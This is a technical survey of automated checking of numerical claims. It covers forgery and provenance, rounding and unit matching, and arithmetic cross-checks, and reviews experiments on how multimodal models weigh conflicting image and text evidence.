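AVerImaTeC does not test whether systems can spot forgeries, since its annotators excluded claims with manipulated images. *M4FC* (Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych, 2025) includes them. Its dataset has 4,982 images and 6,980 claims from 22 fact-checking organisations, and one of its six tasks is to tell authentic images from manipulated or fake ones. Three publicly available detectors, tested without further training, had macro F1 scores of 70.3%, 60.2% and 6.4%. Random guessing would score much higher than 6.4%, so the weakest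 detector probably gave nearly every image the same wrong label or had its labels reversed. Training on older examples from the dataset greatly improved all three detectors.

Knowing that an image is fake may also help less than knowing where it came from. Geng and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to judge claims with different kinds of extra information:

| Information added to the claim and image | F1 |
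|---|---|
| None | 71.9% |
| Whether the image is authentic, from the fact-check | 69.7% |
| Pages found by reverse image search | 77.6% |
| The image's origin and context, from the fact-check | 88.9% |

The smaller Qwen2.5-VL 7B showed the same pattern. One reason is that many of the images are authentic photographs with false captions, which a forgery detector correctly labels as authentic. The 88.9% is an upper limit, because the origin and the verdict come from the same fact-checking article. Current models are also bad at finding the origin themselves. Even with up to 20 pages from a reverse image search, none scored above 7.7 out of 100 at naming an image's original author or publisher, measured by how closely the wording matched the correct answer.

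M4FC's examples of fakes include swapped faces, altered backgrounds and AI-generated images, so its results are weak evidence of how well detectors would handle a table with one altered digit. Such a change affects very few pixels, and a forger can avoid editing an image at all by typing the false figures into a spreadsheet and taking a screenshot.

Provenance marks record where a file came from. Content Credentials, for example, is a standard for attaching a signed history to an image or document. A valid signature can show that a company issued a PDF and that nobody has changed it since. But a screenshot is a new file without that history, and most genuine documents have no such record, so a checker can't treat a missing mark as a sign of forgery.

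The most dangerous forgery for a checker that searches the web is a fake original. If someone publishes a fake annual report on a lookalike website and then circulates a screenshot of it, the two will match exactly. The match is again not independent evidence, because both come from the forger. The checker has to establish who published the document, for instance by starting from the company's official website or a filings database, before it gives the match any weight.

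### When the original is missing or has changed

A checker may be unable to reach an original that exists. Pages go offline or require a login, and software often fails to extract text from the rest, as the competition's organisers found with more than a third of their URLs. AVerImaTeC's annotators saved every source page to the Internet Archive so that later users could still consult it. A checker that finds neither the original nor an archived copy should normally return UNKNOWN, even if dozens of articles repeat the figure.

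A checker is more likely to reach a wrong verdict when the original has changed. If a company or statistical office revises a figure on its website, a genuine screenshot of the old page no longer matches, and a checker could mistake it for a forgery. An archived copy from the right date would settle the question, but screenshots often don't show when they were taken.

Filings databases avoid much of this problem because they keep the original filing and add corrections as separate documents, but the checker still has to find both. In the comparison of EDGAR searches, the SEC's own service returned 14 main documents, including amendments, that the paid index did not. A checker that used only the paid index might therefore confirm a figure that the company had already corrected.

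## When do two figures agree?

Once a checker has found the annual report or filing behind a claim, it still has to decide whether the figure there matches the one in the claim. It should compare the digits last, because they matter only if both figures measure the same thing. A careful comparison asks five questions in order:

1. Do both figures describe the same entity? A parent company and its main subsidiary may publish revenue under nearly the same name.
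2. Do they cover the same period? "2025" can mean the calendar year or a fiscal year, and Apple's fiscal year ends in September.
3. Do they use the same definition? Operating profit and net profit are both "profit".
4. Are they in the same unit and scale, or can the checker convert one to the other?
5. Are the values the same, allowing for rounding?

If a source's figure covers a different entity or period, or uses a different definition, it is not evidence for or against the claim, so the checker should keep looking instead of returning WRONG. If only the unit differs, the checker can convert the figure, but conversion can also cause errors. Huawei's 2019 report gives revenue as both 858,833 million yuan and 122,972 million dollars, which implies a rate of 6.98 yuan to the dollar. A checker that converted at 6.90 would get 124,469 million dollars, about 1.2% more, and might reject a correct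 figure. Number formats also differ between countries. FinCriticalED treats "16,950" and "16.950" as different numbers, which is right for American filings, but a German report would write the first number as "16.950".

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes a verifier that follows most of this order. It relies on XBRL, a format in which companies label each figure in a filing with its concept, period and unit so that software can read it. A language model first proposes which figures a question needs and how to combine them. Ordinary code then searches for each concept, first in the relationships the company declared between its line items, then in a hand-made registry, and finally in the row labels, by comparing their words. The code accepts a labelled figure only if its period and unit also match. If the code can't establish a figure or a formula, the system abstains.

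The system's mistakes show why the early questions matter. It rejected a correct answer about fiscal 2025 because it compared it with figures for 2026. It also mistook the net value of a company's property and equipment for the gross value, and wrongly adjusted for depreciation.

Definitions are especially hard to match by wording. CLAIR-Fin links a table cell to a passage or chart if the row's label appears in the other text. Faria and colleagues acknowledge that this misses equivalent wording and sometimes links unrelated items. The label "operating profit", for instance, also appears inside "adjusted operating profit", which is a different quantity.

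### Rounding

A figure x printed to d decimals stands for a range that extends half a unit in the last place on each side:

x − ½ × 10^−d ≤ true value ≤ x + ½ × 10^−d

"$1.2 billion", rounded to the nearest hundred million, covers everything from 1,150 to 1,250 million dollars. He et al. count "$1.2B" and "1,200 million" as the same fact, and the two do agree, because 1,200 million is within that range. "$1.2B" also agrees with 1,163 million for the same reason. But 1,200 million and 1,163 million don't agree if both are exact to the nearest million. A checker that accepts "1,200 million" as a match for "$1.2B", and then compares 1,200 with the 1,163 in the filing, will reject a correct claim.

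Trailing zeros make this worse, because "1,200 million" may be rounded to the nearest million or to the nearest hundred million. Usually only the context shows which.

It also matters which of the two figures is more precise:

| Claim | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 billion | 1,163 million | RIGHT |
| $1.2 billion | 1,263 million | WRONG |
| 1,163 million | $1.2 billion | UNKNOWN |
| 1,200 million, exact to the million | 1,163 million | WRONG |

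A source confirms a claim if the source's range lies entirely inside the claim's range, and contradicts it if the ranges don't overlap. In the third row the ranges overlap, but the source is too coarse to confirm the claim's last digits, so the checker needs a more precise source.

Hall and colleagues base the tolerance on the filing's precision. If the filing reports a figure in millions, an answer may be off by half a million, and if it reports a percentage to one decimal place, by 0.05 percentage points. This works when a question asks for a figure as precisely as the filing reports it. Applied literally to ordinary prose, the rule would reject "$1.2 billion" for $1,163 million, because the two differ by $37 million.

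Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes a more flexible scheme, developed at the World Bank, for numbers in chatbot answers. The software marks a number as verified only if ordinary code can match it to a stored record of the indicator, entity, time, value, unit and dataset version. A data provider can choose which kinds of match to allow:

- exact equality
- equality after rounding
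- a different way of writing the scale, such as "K" for thousand
- a tolerance, but only if the text includes a word like "about"

Solatorio's example is the Philippines' economic growth in 2024, which was 5.7%. An answer of "6%" passes if the provider allows rounding to whole numbers, although the paper's introduction uses the same 6% as an example of an error. With that setting, "6.4%" would pass too, because the formula rounds both numbers to the precision the provider chose, and 6.4 and 5.7 both round to 6. The range rule accepts "6%", which covers 5.5 to 6.5, but rejects "6.4%", which covers only 6.35 to 6.45, and "6.0%", which covers only 5.95 to 6.05.

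Some users may want more tolerance than rounding allows. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) mentions 5% as a common starting point for deciding whether an accounting error is material, but the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission warn against relying on any single percentage. A checker can avoid choosing a threshold by stating how far apart the figures are.

### Arithmetic checks

A checker can also test figures against one another. Huawei's stated margin of 9.1% covers 9.05% to 9.15%, so with revenue of 858,833 million yuan its operating profit must lie between

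858,833 × 0.0905 ≈ 77,725 and 858,833 × 0.0915 ≈ 78,583

The published 77,835 is inside this range. If a model misread it as 71,835, the margin would be 8.4% and the check would fail, but misreading it as 77,885 would give a margin of 9.07% and pass. Of the 45 ways to get exactly one digit of 77,835 wrong, 20 pass, including every error in the last two digits.

When a check fails, a second check can help show which figure is wrong. If the text also gives revenue growth of 19.1% from 721,202 million in 2018, 2019 revenue must lie between about 858,591 and 859,312 million. If the growth check passes and the margin check fails, the error is probably in the profit or the margin.

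Checking ratios and growth rates won't reveal an error that changes both numbers by the same factor. If a model misses the heading "in millions", it will read revenue as 858,833 yuan and profit as 77,835 yuan, and the margin will still be 9.1%. Only the heading itself or a figure from outside the table can reveal the mistake.

Sums are a stricter check. Apple's gross profit for fiscal 2025 was $195,201 million. Subtracting $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling and administration gives $133,050 million, the operating income in the filing. A misread digit in any one of the four numbers would break the equation, but the result would be the same if a model swapped the two expenses.

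Rounding can also make a correct sum look wrong. Two divisions that earn 1.4 million each appear as 1 and 1 in a table of whole millions, and their total of 2.8 million appears as 3. With n items, the printed total can differ from the sum of the printed items by up to (n + 1)/2 units of the last printed digit.

Missing line items cause more trouble than rounding. Panda took the accounts of 43 large American companies from XBRL filings, kept one consistent version of each, and made altered versions by changing a single figure. The accounts showed only selected line items, and language models had to say whether they contained an error. On a sample of 43 clean and 62 altered accounts, nine of 14 model runs wrongly flagged at least 41 of the clean ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged all 43.

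The models' arithmetic was mostly right. GPT-4.1, for example, added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got 18.2 billion dollars, and reported an error because total current assets were 35.0 billion. The simplified accounts left out the items that made up the other 16.8 billion. For Amazon, it subtracted tax from pre-tax income, got 60.9 billion, and reported an error because net income was 77.7 billion. The difference came from other items, such as income from companies that Amazon partly owns. Panda found that 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms followed this pattern.

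The prompt probably contributed, because it listed simplified sums for the models to check. Panda therefore doesn't treat the results as a ranking of models. The older Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 errors with no false alarms, partly because of a flaw in the test. Changing 532 million by 0.5% had produced 534.66 million in a statement otherwise printed in whole millions, so the decimals revealed the change. After Panda rounded the altered figures, the model found 79% of the errors, still without a false alarm.

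Fixed rules involve the same trade-off. A program that checked 15 relationships known to hold in the clean accounts raised no false alarms but found only 52.8% of the errors in the full benchmark. With 30 relationships, including sums with missing items, it found every error but also flagged every clean account. A checker should therefore treat a failed sum as proof of an error only if the list of items is known to be complete.

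### "Over 200%" and Star Raiders

*MiroEval* describes two claims on which its checker found accurate evidence and still gave a verdict that the final review overturned.

One claim was that revenue from products built on generative AI models had grown by over 200% in a year. The user had attached the fourth-quarter 2025 results of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which give growth of "nearly 400%". The checker answered RIGHT, since 400 is more than 200, but the human annotator and the final review found the claim wrong because it greatly understated the growth.

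The source does imply the claim, but people read "over 200%" as slightly more than 200%, since a writer who knew the figure was close to 400% would normally have said so. Growth of 200% triples revenue, while growth of 400% multiplies it by five. A checker could give such phrases an upper limit too, for example by taking "over 200%" to mean between 200% and 300%. It would need an exception for thresholds, because "growth exceeded our 200% target" is still accurate at 400%.

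The claim may instead describe a different quarter. Google (2025) reported growth of "more than 200%" for the same kind of revenue in its remarks on the third quarter of 2025, which matches the claim almost word for word. The extracted claim names no quarter. If the original report was discussing the third quarter, the claim was correct and the checker should have looked at different evidence. If it was discussing the fourth, which is more likely given the attachment, the AI system that wrote the report had probably picked up an outdated figure, and WRONG was the right verdict. *MiroEval* considers only the fourth quarter. In either case, a checker that checked the period before the value would have noticed that the quarter was missing.

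The other claim was that the video game *Star Raiders* came out in 1979. The checker found a Wikipedia article that gave 1980 as the year Atari published the game, so it answered WRONG and suggested that 1979 might have referred to development or internal demonstrations. The annotator had marked the claim right, and the final review agreed, reasoning that the game was already available in 1979 with Atari's new home computers.

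The 1979 and 1980 dates reflect different definitions of "released". The word may refer to the first copies that reached customers or to the game's publication as a separate product, and the two can fall in different years. However, the final review cites no source for the 1979 date, so RIGHT isn't clearly the correct verdict either. With the evidence it had, the checker could have said only that one article gives 1980 as the year of publication. It should then have searched for when the first copies shipped.

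Company accounts have similar ambiguities. A business may agree to an acquisition in one year, complete it in the next, and include the new subsidiary's revenue only from the completion date.

### Revised figures and percentage points

Two official figures for the same quantity and period can differ because one is a revision of the other. A company may restate last year's revenue after it sells a division, changes an accounting policy or corrects an error. The 2019 column in its 2020 report may then differ from the 2019 column in its 2019 report, though both are genuine. Panda's benchmark includes a check that one year's closing balance equals the next year's opening balance, with the caveat that this holds only if there has been no restatement.

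Statistical offices publish preliminary estimates and revise them as more data arrive. Suppose an office first puts quarterly growth at 0.3% and later lowers the estimate to 0.1%. The claim "the first estimate was 0.3%" remains right, but "the economy grew by 0.3%", which was reasonable when the first estimate came out, no longer matches the current figure. A checker therefore needs to know when the claim was made and which version of the figure it refers to.

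Solatorio includes the dataset version in each record, which lets the software tell a revised figure from a misquoted one. But software that retrieves only the newest version will fail to verify a figure quoted accurately from an earlier one. A checker that finds two versions should report this in its explanation, even if the wording of the claim makes clear which one applies.

Percentage changes can also be ambiguous. Huawei's operating margin fell from 10.2% to 9.1%. A claim that it "fell by 1.1%" would literally mean a fall to about 10.1%, although the writer probably meant 1.1 percentage points. A checker should flag the wording and give both readings.

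Each margin could also be off by up to 0.05 points because of rounding, so the drop could be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.2 points, or from 9.9% to 11.7% in relative terms. The two printed margins are therefore not precise enough to support a relative fall of "10.8%". The checker should calculate the relative fall from the unrounded profits and revenues if it has them.

### How well current systems compare figures

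*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) describes a fact-checking competition with a separate task for numerical and time-related claims in English, Spanish and Arabic. It describes numerical claims as harder for language models to verify than other claims.

In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) tested whether models detect when the number in a true claim has been changed. In one example, the evidence gives an American unemployment rate of 3.5% for February 2020, and the figure in the claim is changed from "3.5%" to "six percent". A model without special training still marked the altered claim true.

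The models received the relevant evidence, so the test measures comparison, not search. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on true claims, before and after the change. The last two columns show Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B before and after training on altered claims.

| Claim | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (true) | 78.1 | 74.7 | 86.4 | 93.2 |
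| Different value, switched between digits and words | 86.1 | 86.1 | 69.6 | 96.3 |
| Different value, with "about" | 92.7 | 92.0 | 85.1 | 95.7 |
| Range that excludes the true value | 93.4 | 92.4 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| Random value of the same length | 90.1 | 92.1 | 87.0 | 99.5 |
| Value made negative | 39.2 | 53.9 | 27.3 | 98.1 |
| Digits replaced by "#" | 17.0 | 19.6 | 8.9 | 100.0 |
| All changes | 74.0 | 73.9 | 62.8 | 97.7 |

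Another version of the trained model reached 98.7% over all the changes. The overall scores understate how well the two commercial models compare numbers, because most of their failures were on claims whose digits had been replaced by "#". The researchers label these claims false, but a claim with no number is better described as impossible to check, and the models could answer only true or false. Excluding these claims raises the two commercial models' scores to roughly 87% and 88%.

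The more serious weakness, shown in the first row, is that GPT-5.4 Pro rejected more than a fifth of the true claims even when given the evidence. A checker that did this would raise many false alarms on a mostly accurate report. The low scores for negative values also matter for finance, but they are based on only 52 claims.

Training works only if it includes altered numbers. When Aarnes and Setty trained the same Qwen model on unchanged claims alone, it accepted 95.8% of the true claims but caught only 8.7% of the altered ones. It had apparently learned to check whether the claim and the evidence were about the same thing and to ignore the number.

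Hall and colleagues compared VeriFin, which uses code to make the final comparison, with a language-model judge. They had language models answer questions about company accounts, then measured how many wrong answers each checker accepted. The questions came from their own set, XBRLFiling, and from selections of two existing benchmarks, FinanceBench and TAT-DQA.

| Answers from | Question set | Wrong answers accepted by the judge | Wrong answers accepted by VeriFin | Correct answers rejected by VeriFin | No decision by VeriFin |
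|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | XBRLFiling (600) | 87 | 0 | 63 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | XBRLFiling (600) | 1 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | FinanceBench (67) | 9 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | TAT-DQA (403) | 31 | 0 | 28 | 80 |

VeriFin accepted no answer known to be wrong from any of the six models tested. For GPT-5.5 on XBRLFiling this is weak evidence, since at most three of its 600 answers were wrong, but the results on the other two sets are strong. XBRLFiling also suits VeriFin unusually well, because its questions come from the same declared relationships that VeriFin uses to find formulas. On the other two sets, VeriFin gave no decision on 20% to 30% of GPT-5.5's answers.

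VeriFin's rejections are harder to interpret. It rejected 6% of GPT-5.5's correct answers on XBRLFiling but 68% of the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B's. If the check depended only on the question and the filing, it should treat a correct answer the same way whichever model wrote it. The answering model may affect the check, or the scoring may count as correct some answers that fall outside VeriFin's narrow tolerance. A rejection from such a system is a good reason to recheck a figure, but it isn't enough for a verdict of WRONG.

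## Which source does a model follow when an image and a text disagree?

Suppose a user uploads a screenshot of Huawei's five-year table, and a web article gives a different revenue for 2019. A careful checker would confirm that both figures cover the same entity and period and use the same unit before comparing the digits. But a multimodal model that is given both sources at once and must answer with one number may just pick one of them. Several experiments since 2025 have examined what determines the choice, and the later ones have overturned much of what the earlier ones seemed to show.

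### "Blind faith in text"

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten models an image, a question about it and a passage of text. GPT-4o wrote the passages, some of which supported the right answer and others a wrong one. Each passage came after a warning that the text might contain errors. The 5,500 questions covered everyday photographs, documents, visual mathematics and the brands shown on web pages.

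The researchers also asked each question with only the image and with only the text, and kept the cases where the two answers differed. They then measured

text preference = answers matching the text ÷ answers matching either source

The table shows results for five of the models on documents when the passage was wrong.

| Model | Accuracy, image only | Accuracy with a wrong passage | Text preference |
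|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 87.0% | 84.6% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 73.6% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.5% | 57.5% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.4% | 38.2% | 52.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 53.6% | 10.0% | 87.8% |

Deng and colleagues called this "blind faith in text". The name suits LLaVA-NeXT, but Claude Sonnet followed the wrong passage in only about 3% of the document conflicts. Its text preference was 29% on visual mathematics, so the task mattered as well as the model. Models also tended to follow the text when they were sure of the answer from the text but unsure of it from the image, and to follow the image in the opposite case.

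Telling a model to focus on the image helped little. Qwen2-VL-7B had an average text preference of 14.2% when told to focus on the image, compared with 16.8% when told to focus on the text. Training worked better, with 1,000 examples raising LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on photographs paired with a wrong passage from 28.7% to 71.3%. Deng and colleagues also found that Phi-3.5 followed the text more often when it came before the image, but later work called this result into question.

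### Making one source harder to read

These tests used clean images, so they could not show whether a model switches sources when one becomes hard to read. In *Which Source Wins?* (August 2026), Ghosh, Gupta and Wang degraded either the image or the text at four levels (clean, light, moderate and heavy) and kept the other source clean. They blurred the images and added noise, and they deleted or replaced 8%, 18% or 35% of the characters in the text.

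The arithmetic test paired an image of one school maths problem with the text of a different one, so the answer showed which problem the model had solved. The chart test paired 229 charts with written reports that supported a different answer to the same question. Its prompt stated that the sources conflicted and that neither had priority.

Counting answers misses changes that are too small to flip a choice, so Ghosh and colleagues also computed a preference margin from the model's probabilities:

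margin = ln P(text's answer) ÷ its number of tokens − ln P(image's answer) ÷ its number of tokens

A positive margin means that the model favours the text. A margin of 1 means that tokens in the text's answer are, on average, about 2.7 times as probable as tokens in the image's answer. Dividing by the number of tokens reduces the advantage of short answers.

For each conflict, they measured how far the margin moved towards the clean source when the other source went from clean to heavily degraded. They then subtracted the movement caused by a degraded image from the movement caused by a degraded text. A positive result means the model reacted more strongly to a degraded text than to a degraded image. The table gives the median for each model. GSM8K and SVAMP are the two sets of arithmetic problems.

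| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | +1.11 | +1.39 | −1.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.06 | −0.73 | −1.36 |
| Idefics3-8B | +3.88 | +6.00 | −2.18 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +1.95 | +3.52 | −1.16 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | +0.62 | +1.23 | −0.28 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | +1.31 | +3.55 | −0.96 |

Five of the six models reacted more to damaged text on arithmetic, while all six reacted more to a damaged image on charts. The chart result held when the researchers replaced each chart with an image of a table containing the same numbers, so it does not depend on bars and axes. Both patterns remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each kind of damage lowered accuracy when the model had only that source. The cause is still unclear because the two set-ups differ in several ways. For example, the written report states the relevant value in a sentence, while the model has to find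 it in the chart.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, using only their answers because the companies' interfaces do not provide the necessary probabilities. With charts, both models reacted more to a damaged image, as the open models did. Neither showed blind faith in text. When the chart was lightly blurred, Luna followed the report in 3.5% of the cases where its answer matched a source, and Gemini in 14.4%. Both followed the report much more often when the blur was moderate or heavy.

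The researchers ran only Luna on arithmetic. It moved 32 percentage points towards the text when the image was degraded and 61 points towards the image when the text was degraded. That matches the open models, but the gap between the two shifts may mostly reflect where Luna started. It followed the text in 60% to 66% of clean cases, so it could move at most about 40 points towards the text and about 60 towards the image. Heavy damage seems to have pushed it nearly all the way in both directions. On charts it already followed the image almost every time, so damaging the report could hardly move it further towards the image. A simpler description is that Luna leans towards the text on arithmetic and the image on charts, and stops following whichever source becomes unreadable.

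The margin has no such ceiling, so it is the better evidence for the open models. In the arithmetic tests, though, its sign matched the model's answer in only 75.4% of cases.

### Adding up the evidence

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (October 2026), Barua, Mahowald and Rudman proposed a formula that explains much of this variation. The formula comes from research on how people combine sight and touch, relying less on the noisier sense.

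For each conflict, the researchers presented the question alone, with the text, with the image, and with both. Each time they measured how strongly the model preferred the text's answer to the image's answer, as the logarithm of the odds between them. The formula predicts the preference when the model has both sources:

s_J = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π_0

- s_J is the model's preference with both sources. It is positive if the model favours the text's answer and negative if it favours the image's.
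- π_0 is its preference with only the question, before it has any evidence.
- e_T is the text's evidence: the preference with only the text, minus π_0.
- e_V is the image's evidence: the preference with only the image, minus π_0. It is usually negative, because the image supports the other answer.
- β_T and β_V are the weights that the model gives to text and image. The researchers estimate them for each model and dataset, and they stay the same from one conflict to the next.

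If both weights were 1, the model would add up the two sources as a calibrated observer would if it treated them as independent.

Suppose the image is a screenshot of Huawei's annual report, which gives revenue of 858,833 million yuan, and the text is a news article that misprints it as 853,833. Let the article's evidence be 3, the screenshot's −2, the weights 0.8 and 1.1, and the prior preference 0. Then

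s_J = 0.8 × 3 + 1.1 × (−2) + 0 = 2.4 − 2.2 = 0.2

The model gives the image more weight but slightly favours the article, with a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.2) ≈ 55%, because the article provides stronger evidence. If compression blurred the screenshot and weakened its evidence to −1, s_J would be 1.3 and the probability of repeating the misprint would be 79%. With a sharper screenshot and evidence of −2.5, s_J would be −0.35 and the model would favour the correct figure. The annual report is the primary source in all three cases, but the formula has no term for this.

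Barua and colleagues tested the formula on 2,765 conflicts with four small open models. They blurred the images and replaced words in the texts in 36 combinations. To make the test harder, they estimated the weights only from combinations with at most one damaged source, then predicted each model's preferences when both were damaged.

The formula explained most of the variation, with an R² (where 1 is a perfect prediction) of 0.85 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 0.80 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.86 for GLM-4.6V-Flash and 0.69 for Gemma3-4B. A rule that always follows the source the model is more confident about reached only 0.45 to 0.61, which suggests that the models blend the sources instead of choosing one. Setting both weights to 1 gave 0.48 to 0.72. For two new kinds of damage, blacked-out pixels and vaguer passages, the estimated weights worked about as well as weights estimated directly from those kinds.

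This gives a different explanation of "blind faith in text". On clean inputs, the average text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the average image evidence for every model and dataset. The reason is probably that the passages state the answer outright, while the model has to work it out from the image. A model can then follow the text most of the time without giving text any special trust. Qwen3.5-4B is an example, since it gave text less weight than images on all three datasets:

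| Questions about | Text evidence ÷ image evidence | Text weight ÷ image weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1.44 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Everyday photographs | 2.03 | 0.56 | 1.14 |
| Other real-world scenes | 2.88 | 0.68 | 1.94 |

A product above 1 means that, leaving the prior aside, the model favours the text on average. The model leaned towards the image on documents and towards the text on real-world scenes, mainly because the strength of the evidence differed between the two.

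Barua and colleagues shrank every image to about 276,000 pixels, roughly a fifteenth of the average document scan. At that size, a slight blur was enough to make Qwen3.5-4B switch from the image to the text for documents. It would probably take more blur at full size. The researchers also measured the probabilities of two given answers, not what a model writes freely. When they let the models reason and choose between the answers, the choice matched the preference calculated by the formula in 75% to 82% of the cases where the model chose consistently.

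### Order and form

The formula has no term for the order of the sources, and the main experiment always put the image first. *Same Evidence, Different Judgments* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested order by itself. Each prompt told the model to answer from the attached image, then gave it the image and a false description of the image, and ended with a question. Only the order of the image and the description changed. The table shows how often the model gave the image's answer.

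| Model | Image set | Image only | Image first, false text last | False text first, image last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GQA | 91.5% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| Idefics3-8B | GQA | 89.6% | 41.0% | 67.7% |
| Pixtral-12B | GQA | 91.5% | 23.5% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | VQAv2 | 99.2% | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Idefics3-8B | VQAv2 | 97.5% | 66.9% | 95.0% |
| Pixtral-12B | VQAv2 | 97.1% | 61.7% | 75.8% |

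The models could read the images and were told to answer from them, but the false description still changed many answers. Moving the image to the end recovered 12 to 28 percentage points. Speech recordings with false transcripts or descriptions showed the same pattern, with gains of 9.8 to 27.5 points. When the text was unrelated to the image, order changed the vision models' answers by less than three points, so the effect of order depends on the text conflicting with the image.

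An explicit rule to prioritise the image when the description conflicted with it did not remove the order effect, which was still 89% to 145% of its original size. A checker who tells a model to trust the primary source may therefore still get answers that depend on order.

Deng and colleagues found in 2025 that putting the image last increases reliance on text. Li and colleagues got a conflicting result and traced the difference to the prompt. In the 2025 test, the task instructions and the warning about errors moved together with the text. With that layout, they saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where moving the image to the end lowered the share of answers that followed the image from 42.6% to 28.9%. They then compared two layouts on 807 questions that the model could answer from either source alone. Moving the image to the end lowered the share by 28.6 points in the original layout,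 but raised it by 9.5 points when the instructions and the warning stayed in front of both sources. The earlier test had therefore mostly measured the effect of where the instructions were placed.

The form of the evidence matters too. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, gave 13 models the same kind of passage either as typed text or as an image of that text, so only the form differed. They used questions that a model answered consistently from memory and passages that contradicted its answer. Their measure was

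gap = 100 × (rate of following the image − rate of following the text) ÷ (sum of the two rates)

When given a single passage from the ConflictQA dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed it 2.5 times as often when it was an image as when it was text, a gap of 43 percentage points. The gap was 15 points in the same direction for GPT-5.4 and under 10 points in either direction for the open models.

The researchers then gave each model two passages, one as text and one as an image, that contradicted each other and the model's memory. The table shows the gap on ConflictQA for six of the models.

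| Model | Image first | Image last |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +79 | +85 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2 | +63 |
| GPT-4o | +4 | −19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | −19 | +66 |
| InternVL3-38B | −21 | +85 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −82 | −86 |

Eight of the 13 models switched between preferring the image and preferring the text when the order of the passages was swapped. On a second dataset, NQ-Swap, six did. Models usually shifted toward the later passage, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, but GPT-4o shifted toward the earlier one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's strong preference for images was also weaker on NQ-Swap, where its gaps were only +4 and +19.

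Attempts to correct these preferences had mixed results. A prompt telling the model to consider both kinds of evidence together raised GPT-5.4's gap from +2 to +71 when the image came first. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on conflicting evidence reduced its gap from +74 to +52 when the image came last, but barely changed its preference for text when the image came first (−69 to −67).

When Lee and colleagues prepared images for Qwen2.5-VL the way LLaVA's software does, Qwen2.5-VL's single-passage gap on NQ-Swap went from about +10 to −37, close to LLaVA's own −35. The way software resizes and divides a screenshot can therefore change which source a model follows. Colouring only the answer words also shifted the balance between image and text much more than recolouring the whole passage did, so highlighting a number in a screenshot before uploading it may affect how much the model relies on the image.

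### Recognising a false claim and following it anyway

Models may be misreading the image, but a November 2026 experiment by a different team suggests that this only partly explains these results. In *MM-SystemOneBias*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied decision models, which choose from a fixed set of answers and give a probability for each without writing out their reasoning. Such models are attractive for checkers because a verdict is also a choice from a fixed set.

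The researchers added a short false description to images in tasks such as inspecting factory products and classifying documents. On average, the false descriptions turned 18.8% of the decision models' correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 33.4% for the five general models also tested. Decision models followed the false description in 43% of the factory inspections they had originally got right, but in only about 8% of the document classifications.

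For 456 cases, the researchers also presented the false description by itself and asked whether it was true of the image. The decision models correctly rejected it 86.5% of the time, yet got 26.4% of the tasks wrong when the same description accompanied them. Some of these errors may have had other causes, since the models also got about a quarter of the benchmark's original tasks wrong with no misleading text. The breakdown is more informative:

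| When asked separately, the model | Errors on the task | Errors with an instruction to rely on the image first |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the false description | 21.5% | 14.7% |
| Accepted the false description | 55.0% | 52.4% |

Misreading clearly leads to more errors, since the error rate is much higher in the second row. But the models rejected the description so often that the first row accounts for roughly 70% of all errors. In many of these cases the model could evidently recognise the falsehood when asked directly, but did not do so during the task. The instruction helped mainly in those cases.

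The team also added conclusions attributed to different sources. A wrong conclusion attributed to an earlier system turned 13.4% of the decision models' correct answers into wrong ones. The share was 17.2% for a user's opinion, 20.9% for a strongly worded one and 29.1% for a tool's output. Correct conclusions attributed to tools also fixed the most errors, so models do respond to the stated source. This is a crude way to judge authority, though, because a conclusion labelled as a tool's output can still be wrong.

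### Noticing that the sources disagree

In most of these experiments, the model had to pick one of two answers, whereas a real checker could also report the conflict or abstain. The results therefore cannot show how often a model would have flagged the conflict if allowed to. Some benchmarks do allow for these responses. *EviBench* (2026) has 3,182 questions about products, 426 of them with conflicting evidence, and requires the model to abstain if the conflict remains unresolved. *When Image and Text Disagree* (Catapang, 2026) introduced a benchmark for contradictions between retrieved evidence in different forms.

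Some evidence also suggests that models often miss conflicts in long documents. In *When Figures Disagree with Text*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to review 31 complete scientific papers. Each paper contained a chart, diagram or table that contradicted the text, according to its original human reviewers. The researchers did not mention any error in the prompt. Of 1,445 reviews, 60.6% mentioned the faulty item, but two AI graders judged that only 3.3% identified the contradiction. The true rate may be lower, because two of the researchers checked 19 of the cases the graders had accepted and confirmed only 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 37 of the 47 accepted reviews.

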